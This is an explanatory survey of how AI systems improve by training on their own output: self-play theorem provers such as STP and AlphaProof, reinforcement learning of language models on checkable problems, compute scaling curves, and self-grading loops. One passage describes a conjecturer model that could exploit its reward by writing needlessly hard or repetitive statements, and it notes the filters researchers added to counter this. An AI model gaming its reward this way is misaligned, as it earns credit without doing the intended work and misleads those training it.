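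Dong and Ma measured the shortage of successful proofs in their experiments. At one point their model had proved 11.4% of the statements and made about 2.5 million attempts at the 79,000 that remained. Only 131 attempts succeeded, or about one in 19,000. Training on 131 proofs hardly changes a model that has already trained on many thousands, so the next round fails in nearly the same way and the improvement curve flattens. Go doesn't have this problem because every finished game has a winner, which provides some information.

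A rough calculation shows why proving a hard theorem directly can take so many attempts. Suppose a proof needs three ideas, and the model finds each of them in one attempt out of 100. It will find all three in one attempt out of a million. Suppose instead that it first practises on three easier theorems that need one idea each. It should prove each after about 100 attempts, and if training then makes it find these ideas reliably, proving the hard theorem takes hundreds of attempts in total, because the attempts for each idea add up instead of multiplying. This works only if the easier theorems exist and what the model learns from them carries over to the hard one.

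### Conjectures just within reach

STP (Self-play Theorem Prover) generates the easier theorems itself, using one language model as both conjecturer and prover. The conjecturer takes a theorem that the model has already proved, along with a lemma from the proof, and writes a related statement. The prover makes 32 attempts at each selected conjecture and at each unproved statement from the original collection.

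The conjecturer then trains on the conjectures that the prover solved in one to eight of the 32 attempts. Once the prover solves similar conjectures more than eight times out of 32, they drop out of the training data, and the conjecturer has to write harder ones. This keeps the difficulty matched to the prover's ability, much as an equally strong opponent does for a Go program.

In one case, the conjecturer started from the statement that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1. It proposed that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every positive integer n, which is harder but can be proved with similar techniques.

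A conjecturer could exploit this reward by writing ugly statements that are hard for no interesting reason, or by repeating one topic that earns a high reward. Dong and Ma therefore removed conjectures that were long compared with their shortest proof, and gave more weight to those resembling the remaining unproved statements. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that the conjectures still tend to cluster around a few topics.

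STP's prover solved at least 47% of the conjectures, but with 131 successful attempts, it proved at most 0.17% of the previously unproved statements. After 48 rounds, 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, while the best earlier result from expert iteration was 13.2%.

That comparison somewhat overstates STP's advantage, because the earlier result came from a different model and search method. Dong and Ma also ran a fairer test with Isabelle, another proof assistant. They took two snapshots from an STP run and continued training each with plain expert iteration, using the same number of attempts per round. STP outperformed expert iteration from both starting points, so the conjectures made a difference.

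No prover could reach 100%, because some of the statements are unprovable. Dong and Ma examined 20 statements that STP had failed to prove and found that 13 were unprovable, often because the original problem had left out an assumption. They estimate that a perfect prover would prove between 38.7% and 68.5% of all the statements. By that estimate, STP had proved between 42% and 74% of the provable ones.

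The skill carried over well to miniF2F. STP solved 61.2% of the problems with 128 attempts per problem, while DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, trained from the same starting model, solved 60.2% with 102,400. On ProofNet, which contains university-level problems, STP led by only 23.9% to 22.0% at 3,200 attempts. Conjectures generated from an existing collection may stay close to its level of difficulty.

Minimo, an earlier system from *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024), started with even less. It began with a randomly initialised model and the axioms of a mathematical domain, and learned to pose and prove its own conjectures. It worked in a simplified setting and ran for only five rounds, so it provides little evidence of how long such a loop can keep improving. The theory is also at an early stage. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem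 Proving Algorithms* (2026) notes that most existing analysis of self-play deals with opponents, whereas a prover and a conjecturer cooperate. It studies when the pair can enlarge the set of theorems they can prove.

### AlphaProof's eighty million problems

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a network of 3 billion parameters with a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's. Its training problems came from a language model that translated about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, often producing several versions of the same problem. The translation took about 100,000 days of processing time on Google's TPU chips, more than the 80,000 used by the main training run that followed.

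Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still learn from them because it tried to disprove each statement as often as it tried to prove it, and Lean can check a disproof like any other proof. When statements like the 13 unprovable ones in Dong and Ma's sample are false, they can therefore supply training data instead of using up attempts on proofs that don't exist.

The network learned nothing from failed attempts, so the choice of problems mattered. New problems and those that AlphaProof had recently solved in only some attempts got a weight of 1. Problems it kept failing got 0.1, and problems it solved every time got 0.001. Hubert and colleagues also increased the search from 250 simulations to as many as 16,000 after repeated failures. Like STP, AlphaProof worked mostly on problems near the limit of its ability, but it picked them from a huge stock instead of inventing them.

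During the main run, the share of training problems that AlphaProof had neither proved nor disproved fell steadily, and its results on three sets of unseen problems kept improving. The final network solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search. In Hex, by contrast, a player could make up for less training by searching more.

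For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again on the problem at hand. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. AlphaProof then runs its usual training loop on the variants and the original problem together, until it proves the original or runs out of compute. The results for past IMO problems (without geometry) and problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, show what each budget bought. The last two columns are calculated from the others:

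| Compute per problem | Method | IMO | Putnam | IMO gain per doubling | Putnam gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 33.2% | 27.9% | – | – |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 43.7% | 39.4% | 1.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 50 TPU-days | Training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% | 1.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 500 TPU-days | Training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% | 1.3 points | 3.2 points |

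On the IMO problems the curve is close to log-linear over a 360,000-fold increase in compute, even though the method changes halfway. The Putnam curve is less regular and gets steeper at the end. Neither curve shows what search alone would have achieved with 500 TPU-days, so we can't determine from the table exactly how much the variants added.

AlphaProof also attempted the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 IMO, which people had translated into Lean. It proved three, after two to three days of training on variants of each. One was the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system that solved the geometry problem, AlphaProof scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

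The two problems AlphaProof failed to solve were both in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. On past IMO problems, AlphaProof with its largest budget solved 20.3% in combinatorics, 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory. The translation system was also weakest in combinatorics. In a test on 50 IMO problems, it correctly translated 33% of the combinatorics problems, 81% in algebra and 77% in number theory. AlphaProof may therefore have had too few good combinatorics problems to train on. Another possible explanation is that combinatorics is awkward to express in Lean, which would make both translating and proving harder. Even experts failed to translate one of the two unsolved problems on the first day.

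### Provers with published training runs in 2026

*OptProver* (2026) reports a curve over rounds of expert iteration on problems from the mathematics of optimisation. The first round brought the largest gain and each later round a smaller one. Its explanation is that early rounds solve the easy and moderate problems, leaving hard ones with long proofs that allow little room for error. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a 10-step proof in 35% of attempts but a 40-step proof in only 1.5%.

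Smaller gains in each round don't necessarily mean that a ceiling is near, because a logarithmic curve like that of Polu and colleagues also rises less with every round. Telling a logarithmic curve from one that is approaching a ceiling takes many more rounds than most teams can run.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean to check individual tactics as well as whole proofs, so the model can also learn from the good steps in a failed proof. Starting from STP's trained model, this method added 2.5 points on miniF2F with 64 attempts per problem, while rewarding only complete proofs added 1.2. The gains are modest, but training used only 10,000 samples.

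*OProver* (2026) adds each newly checked proof to both its training data and a library that the prover can retrieve from in the next round. The collection has reached 1.77 million statements and 6.86 million proofs. Like AlphaProof, OProver focuses its reinforcement learning on theorems that it proves in some attempts but not others.

These training loops no longer need a giant company's budget. Hubert and colleagues thought that training on AlphaProof's scale was probably beyond most academic groups. In October 2026, *NanoProof* described a complete run on 96,967 machine-translated statements, less than an eight-hundredth of the number of problems AlphaProof had. The run used one machine with eight GPUs and two more machines for ordinary processing.

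### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The 1859 hypothesis is about where the zeros of a certain function lie, which determines how closely the count of prime numbers follows its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean source code, but no paper. The code is about 17 million lines long.

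A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof. They first checked the statement, which is the weak point of a formal proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the statement of Alpöge's theorem exactly matched Mathlib's existing version of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

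*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. Lean could therefore certify the argument before anyone had written it out in full for people to read. This matters for a training loop because the verifier still works on proofs that its users can't check by hand.

The result shows that AI provers can go beyond theorems people have already proved. Four years earlier, Polu and colleagues' model had struggled to connect three steps of reasoning. But the proof doesn't show how much of this progress came from training on self-generated proofs. The release included no training curve, and its makers did not disclose what part such proofs had played in Claude's training. Larger models, human mathematics in the training data, more compute per problem and Alpöge's own contribution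 could all have mattered.

An earlier attempt gives a second data point. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had found another result about the Riemann zeta function along the way. A single problem is either solved or unsolved, so even a prover that improves by the same small amount with every doubling of compute will at some point appear to leap. The change from failure to success in three months therefore doesn't show that the underlying improvement was sudden. AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems in a Putnam competition, according to the timeline of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, but a log-linear, an accelerating or an S-shaped curve could pass through that one result.

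## Reinforcement learning of language models on checkable problems

STaR and ReST-EM collect correct answers to a whole list of problems before training the model again. Reinforcement learning uses shorter rounds, training the model after each small batch of problems, and it learns from wrong answers as well as correct ones. A long run has thousands of these rounds, so researchers can follow its improvement curve in much finer detail.

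### Learning from a group of answers

One of the first public curves of this kind came from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. A program rewarded answers for a correct final result or code that passed its tests, and gave equal weight to following the required format. The model had already learned from ordinary text, but DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions at this stage.

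The update depends on how each answer compares with the other answers to the same problem. DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, leaving out the format reward. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the words of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to their advantages. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success gets more weight. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, no answer differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

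GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the probability of a word, and it penalises the model for differing from an earlier copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced that copy every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over the full run.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps. Its pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the final score to 86.7%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

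Part of the rise came from a change of settings at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Both the score and the length of the answers jumped at that point. The last fifth of the curve was therefore produced under a different setting from the rest.

### Estimating the ceiling halfway through a run

A single run that was changed near the end can't show where its curve would have levelled off. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the early part of a run predicts the rest. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 100,000 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

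Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of training, and every 100 steps they measured the share of correct answers on these, with 16 attempts at each. To the results they fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R is the share of correct answers after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and a larger B makes the curve steeper.

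In an invented example, a model starts at 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.60, with a midpoint of 10,000 hours and B = 1. After 10,000 hours it scores 0.30 + 0.30/2 = 0.45. The next three doublings of compute raise the score to 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57, gains of 5, 4 and about 3 points. The score keeps rising gradually, and far beyond the midpoint each doubling closes about half of the remaining distance to the ceiling.

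In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000, and the later results closely followed the prediction. They also trained a larger model, Meta's Llama-4 Scout, and a curve fitted to its first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted its results up to 45,000. Scout had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

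The first prediction covers only one doubling, and a doubling late in a run may not change much. In the invented example, going from 40,000 to 80,000 hours adds less than 3 points. Three repeats of the same training run gave ceilings that varied by about 2 points either way. The prediction for Scout covers almost a threefold increase, so it is a somewhat harder test.

The formula also let the researchers separate changes that raise the ceiling from changes that only bring the model to it sooner:

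| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the last layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | No clear gain |
| A different update formula (CISPO instead of DAPO) | Rose | Slightly faster in the final method |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Rose | Slower at first |
| Larger batches of problems | Rose | Slower at first |
| Sending new weights at once to the machines that write answers | About the same | Much faster |
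| More answers per problem but fewer problems per batch | No change | No change |

The program that generates answers and the program that calculates updates assign slightly different probabilities to the same word. The update uses the ratio of those probabilities, so rounding errors can push the model in the wrong direction. The precision fix reduces this mismatch by calculating the last layer with 32-bit numbers.

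A developer who compared methods only in short runs would sometimes choose the wrong one. For example, small batches looked better at first, but large ones overtook them.

The ceilings in the table depend on the combination of settings used. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then undid them one at a time, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Removing the precision fix now made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still hurt Scout. The other changes had apparently made training less sensitive to rounding errors. The fix did raise the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, but other developers can't expect the same gain.

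### Straight lines and S-curves

Other developers have reported log-linear curves, which have no ceiling. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Muse Spark's pass@1 and pass@16 on its training problems grew log-linearly with the number of reinforcement-learning steps. Accuracy on tasks outside the training data also rose smoothly, which matters more because a model can partly memorise its training problems.

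Training steps are an imperfect measure of compute, because a step uses more compute when the model writes longer answers. Muse Spark's answers on some tests grew longer, then became much shorter under a penalty for thinking time, and then grew again. A curve that is straight when plotted against steps may therefore bend when plotted against compute.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both formulas, the straight line and the S-shaped curve, on the same runs. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on those plus 5,000 programming problems. Up to step 200, both formulas fitted the scores almost perfectly. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the total compute. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run flattened, and the S-shaped curve predicted its average score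 and several of its mathematics results better than the straight line did.

The invented example shows why the two formulas are so hard to tell apart. At its midpoint, the S-curve rises by

(A − R₀) × B × ln 2 / 4

per doubling of compute, which is 0.30 × 0.693 / 4, or 5.2 points. A straight line with that slope gives nearly the same scores for a while:

| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
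|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 36.0% | 34.6% |
| 5,000 | 40.0% | 39.8% |
| 10,000 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 20,000 | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| 40,000 | 54.0% | 55.4% |
| 80,000 | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| 160,000 | 58.2% | 65.8% |

Between 5,000 and 20,000 hours, the two differ by at most 0.2 points, far less than the noise in a typical run, but by 80,000 hours the line has passed the 60% ceiling. Cheng and colleagues derived a similar result from a simplified model of training in which the language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. The largest possible error of either formula grows with the square of the range it covers.

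The mathematics-only run could be an S-curve that had not yet started to flatten. The experiment extends less than one doubling beyond the fitted range, so it can't show that the two runs follow different laws. The extra programming problems may simply have brought the second run to its flatter part sooner. Scores on programming and planning tests were also much noisier than the mathematics scores, and neither formula predicted them reliably.

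Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, chose a straight line over an S-curve because they wanted to know what determines the slope before the curve nears its ceiling. The ceiling can be measured only in a run long enough to approach it, and of the models they studied this way, only the smallest, with 20 million parameters, had such runs.

One study used chess because researchers could train many small language models on it from scratch. The models were pretrained on human games and then trained on examples of written analysis. During reinforcement learning, they solved chess puzzles and received a reward only if every move was correct. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the scores of models that had seen more human games rose more for each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. This gain grew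 roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of pretraining data, with a correlation of 0.84. Models that predicted human moves better before reinforcement learning also solved more puzzles after it.

A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern over 14 stages of pretraining, from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. The software company Cursor reported related evidence from programming in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor gave a model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then trained each version with identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after pretraining earned higher rewards.

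More pretraining therefore shifts the improvement curve upwards and makes it steeper. AlphaZero learned from random play without any human games, but these language models needed human data to make good use of their own experience. In the chess experiments, a small budget was best used mostly for pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

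Larger models also learn faster, up to a point. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports on 63 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, trained on 50,000 mathematics problems. Within each size, error on the test fell by roughly the same proportion for each doubling of compute, and that proportion was larger for larger models. The rate for a model of size N was approximately

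k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N).

A model of size N₀ learns at half the maximum rate, K_max, and a model three times that size learns at three quarters of K_max. Under this formula, increasing a model's size eventually stops making its improvement curve steeper.

### Training longer or thinking longer

A language model can also score higher by writing out more reasoning before it answers, much as a Go program plays better with more search. In 2024 OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, with two charts of AIME scores. One plotted the score against training compute and the other against the compute used to answer, known as inference compute. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared their slopes. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, also used a later chart that combined o1 with its successor o3:

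| What increased | Increase | AIME score | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute, o1 | 100 × | 20% to 80% | 30 points |
| Training compute, o1 | 100 × | 33% to 66% | about 16 points |
| Training compute, o1 to o3 | 10,000 × | 26% to 88% | about 16 points |

Each tenfold increase in training compute improves performance about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. To match the gain from 10 times more inference compute, a developer therefore needs about 100 times more training compute, and to match the gain from 100 times more, about 10,000 times more.

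As a check, Ord compared how many tokens each model needs to reach a given score. If o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, as Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* also infers from OpenAI's chart, it should need about a third as many tokens, and it does. GPT-5 likewise needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other tests, but this comparison is weaker because OpenAI hasn't said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had.

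Poor returns didn't matter much while reinforcement learning used little compute. If it uses 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining compute, or by about 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, which is 5.5 times as much. A chart from xAI suggested that reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 already used as much compute as pretraining in July 2025.

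Ord then estimated that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning. This estimate also relies on a second conversion rate, in which 100 times more pretraining is equivalent to about 1,000 times more inference compute. He cites Jones's Hex experiments among the evidence, but Jones's figure for 10 times more training, applied twice, gives about 225 instead of 1,000. That would lower the estimate to about 50,000 times, which is still far beyond any developer's budget.

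Ord's forecast for the near future was less firm. In the October 2025 version of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning from a further tenfold increase in RL compute before cheap gains ran out. In the November version, Ord allowed for one or two jumps from a 10-fold or 100-fold increase.

The research group Epoch AI replied in February 2026 with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* The group agrees that more inference compute is often the more efficient choice on tasks a model can already solve, but objects that the estimate rests on a few points from charts without numbers on the horizontal axis. Ord's November version partly addresses this objection by including a version of the o1 chart with relative compute marked, which confirms the hundredfold range, but the number of points is still small.

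Epoch AI's stronger objection is that the slope depends on the training method. Khatri and colleagues found that their final method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If developers could double the slope on OpenAI's charts, ten times more training would improve performance as much as ten times more inference compute. But Khatri and colleagues used much less compute than OpenAI did, so a developer whose method is already good may not be able to get the same improvement. OpenAI may also have improved its method between o1 and o3. If so, the measured slope partly reflects those improvements, and more training under a fixed method would help even less than Ord estimated.

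According to the same reply, inference may not stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, though smaller models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in practice.

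Meta's log-linear curve for Muse Spark supports the general shape that Ord assumed, but it doesn't establish the exchange rate between training and inference compute. A laboratory would have to publish the effects of both on the same test, with both kinds of compute measured in the same units. Models have improved greatly since Ord's forecast, but without such figures we can't tell how much of the improvement came from more reinforcement learning.

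### New abilities or more reliable ones

Reinforcement learning could raise a model's score by making it more likely to give correct answers that it already gives sometimes, which researchers call sharpening, or by leading it to solutions that it would otherwise practically never have found. The difference affects how far the curve can rise, since a model that only sharpens will stop improving once it reliably solves the problems it could already solve sometimes.

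In 2025, the evidence seemed to conflict on whether reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve. According to Cheng and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found that it raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k when k was large, so the original model solved more problems when given enough attempts. ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, reported that longer training did expand what the model could solve.

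Several studies from 2026 agree with Yue and colleagues. *What Broke & Why* found that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *Flat-RLVR*, a model trained with GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems the original could solve and gained 5.4%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* looked at 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right after it. The original model solved each within 64 attempts.

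The training method offers a simple explanation. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model learns nothing from problems where all its attempts fail, and these are exactly the problems where it would need a new approach. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that without outside help, such as search or a stronger model's solutions, training mostly redistributes probability among answers the model already gives.

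Opposing results come mainly from agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. After three rounds of training, the agent in *KARL* (2026) scored higher with its best of two attempts than the original model did with its best of 16. Cursor likewise found that Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose throughout training.

But sharpening alone can produce a result like KARL's. Suppose the original model solves each problem in 10% of attempts and the trained model in 60%. The trained model then solves 84% of the problems within two attempts, and the original solves 81% within 16, although both can solve the same problems. To rule this out, researchers would have to give the original model hundreds of attempts or more. KARL's agent also solved some problems that it had previously failed to solve, which is more direct evidence. But a few such successes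 can be luck, as Xu and colleagues showed with their untrained copy of Qwen3-8B.

Cheng and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts per problem and found that pass@1024 rose on some tasks and fell on others. On a task called BoxNet, which the original Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On the 2024 AIME, pass@1 rose but pass@1024 fell. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the change on a set of programming contests. Large gains tended to appear where the original model had solved few problems. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was still higher pass@1 with lower pass@1024.

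The AIME results need some caution because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. A model whose guesses vary more is more likely to hit the right answer by accident, so reinforcement learning could lower pass@1024 partly by making guesses less varied.

Testing with 1,024 attempts also doesn't establish whether the extra BoxNet solutions were new. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) strictly defines a new ability as solving a problem that the original model could not solve with any number of attempts. But under ordinary random sampling, a language model gives every possible sequence of words at least a tiny probability, so almost nothing would meet this definition. A problem that the original model solves once in 100,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of being solved at least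 once in 1,024. If training raises the success rate to 1%, the model will almost certainly solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Users would gain a new ability in practice, even though training only made an existing solution more likely.

The chess experiments avoid some of this difficulty because the researchers could estimate the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also raised some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it often strengthened wrong moves too. These mixed effects explain how pass@1 can rise while pass@16 barely changes, as happened in their larger models.

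A model that makes the right move with a probability of 4% will find it in about 25 attempts on average. A puzzle that requires three such moves in a row would take more than 15,000 attempts on average, because the probabilities multiply. The same is true of a proof that requires several ideas. By making several rare steps common, training can enable a model to complete solutions that the original model would almost never have completed.

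The results of reinforcement learning also depend on how long it runs and what training precedes it. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a short run mainly taught the model to present its answers in the required format. When the researchers continued for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau, accuracy measured without regard to formatting rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a partly pretrained model, but only sharpened what the same model could already do if it had first studied written solutions to the training problems. The researchers suspect that the solutions had already taught the model most of what it could otherwise have discovered for itself.

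Not everyone accepts a rise in pass@k as evidence that training added new ability. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training. Its pass@1 on grade-school problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still call this sharpening, partly because the original model could already solve nearly all the problems. They also planted mistakes in worked solutions and tested how well a simple program could detect them from the model's internal activity. Detection was about equally good at every stage, so training had not given the model a clearer internal representation of mistakes. These results cover only one small model and one kind of knowledge, and the original model had only 5.5 points left to gain in pass@256.

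## Models that grade their own answers or write their own problems

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems needs many problems, each with a known answer or a test. A model that graded its own answers would need only the problems, and one that also wrote the problems would not need to be given problems, answers or tests. When researchers have tried these approaches, performance has typically risen for a few rounds and then flattened or fallen. The most successful methods still rely on something outside the model.

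### The gap between answering and checking

A model can improve by grading its own work only if it recognises correct answers better than it produces them. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, credit Song and colleagues with formalising this advantage as the generation-verification gap. For a model that trains on the answers it selects, we can write the gap as

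accuracy of the selected answers − accuracy of all its answers.

A common selection method is majority vote, in which the model answers each problem many times and treats its most common answer as correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 60% of attempts on 70 out of 100 problems. On the other 30, it gives the right answer in only 20% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 50%. Its average accuracy is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%, but its most common answer is right on 70% of the problems, a gap of 22 points.

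Training on the most common answers closes this gap. If each round halved it, accuracy would rise from 48% to 59%, 64.5%, and about 67%, eventually leveling off at 70%. By then the model would give the same answer to a problem every time, so selecting among its answers would no longer help. It would also have stopped giving the right answers it occasionally gave on the other 30 problems. It can get past 70% only if what it learns from the 70 problems corrects its most common answer on some of the other 30.

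### Imitating reference answers

Two methods from 2024 started much of this work. Self-Rewarding Language Models had a model score its own answers and trained it to prefer the high-scoring ones. SPIN instead used a dataset of questions with reference answers. The model answered the same questions, and training made the reference answers more likely and the model's own answers less likely. In the next round, the improved model wrote new answers to compare with the references.

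SPIN is therefore a form of imitation, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, point out. They prove that in an idealised version, a standard measure D of the distance between the model's answers and the reference answers shrinks geometrically:

D after k rounds ≤ (1 − 1/β)^k × D at the start,

where β is at least 1 and limits how far each round moves the model. With β = 2, the distance at least halves each round. Once the model writes like the dataset, SPIN has no difference left to learn from, so the dataset sets the ceiling.

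Li and colleagues ran SPIN and their own variant, SPIF, on Qwen3-4B with 50,000 reference answers. These are the average scores on four general tests, calculated from their results:

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 63.2 | 64.0 | 64.4 | 64.8 |
| SPIF | 63.2 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 66.7 |

Both curves flatten quickly. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same reference answers gave 64.9, so three rounds of SPIN gained nothing over it. When Li and colleagues continued SPIF to six rounds, the scores levelled off after the third.

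### Grading logic puzzles

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues at Google, 2026) measured how much a model loses by grading itself instead of using true answers. It used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, if Ann says "Ben and I are both knaves", she must be a knave, because a knight couldn't truthfully say that. Her statement is therefore false, so Ben is a knight. Harder puzzles have more people.

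Google's Gemma 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. An answer counted as good if at least 60% of its verdicts were "correct" and as bad if at least 60% were "incorrect". The researchers discarded the other answers and trained the model to prefer the good ones to the bad ones. The training puzzles had two or three people, while the test puzzles had two to eight.

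The model started at 31.0% on the test, and one round of this loop raised its score to 40.7%. In a second version, the model also criticised and rewrote its answers, and it scored 42.2%. Three rounds on the same puzzles gave 44.1%, and a round on easy puzzles followed by one on puzzles with four or five people gave 44.8%. With true answers, the model reached 46.6% after one round and 53.3% after the same easy-then-harder sequence. The model therefore scored about 4 to 6 points lower with self-grading than with true answers after one round, and 8.5 points lower after two.

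Qi and colleagues also varied the share of verdicts that an answer needed. In the table, every second-round result starts from the 40.7% model, and every third-round result starts from the 43.3% model:

| Share of verdicts required | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38.4% | 40.4% | 44.1% |
| 60% | 40.7% | 43.3% | 42.5% |
| 70% | 39.6% | 42.7% | 40.4% |
| 80% | 39.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
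| True answers in this round | 46.6% | 53.2% | 52.6% |

In the third round, three of the four self-graded versions did worse than the model they started from. The reported 44.1% is the best of the four, and a developer without the correct answers couldn't have known which one to keep. The average of the four is 42.4%, almost the same as in the second round.

The last row shows that the model's own grading had limited its improvement, not the puzzles. After one or two self-graded rounds, a single round with true answers on the same puzzles added about 9 to 13 points. When a self-graded round on harder puzzles instead followed a round with true answers, the four versions ranged from 45.4% to 48.0%, with no gain on average.

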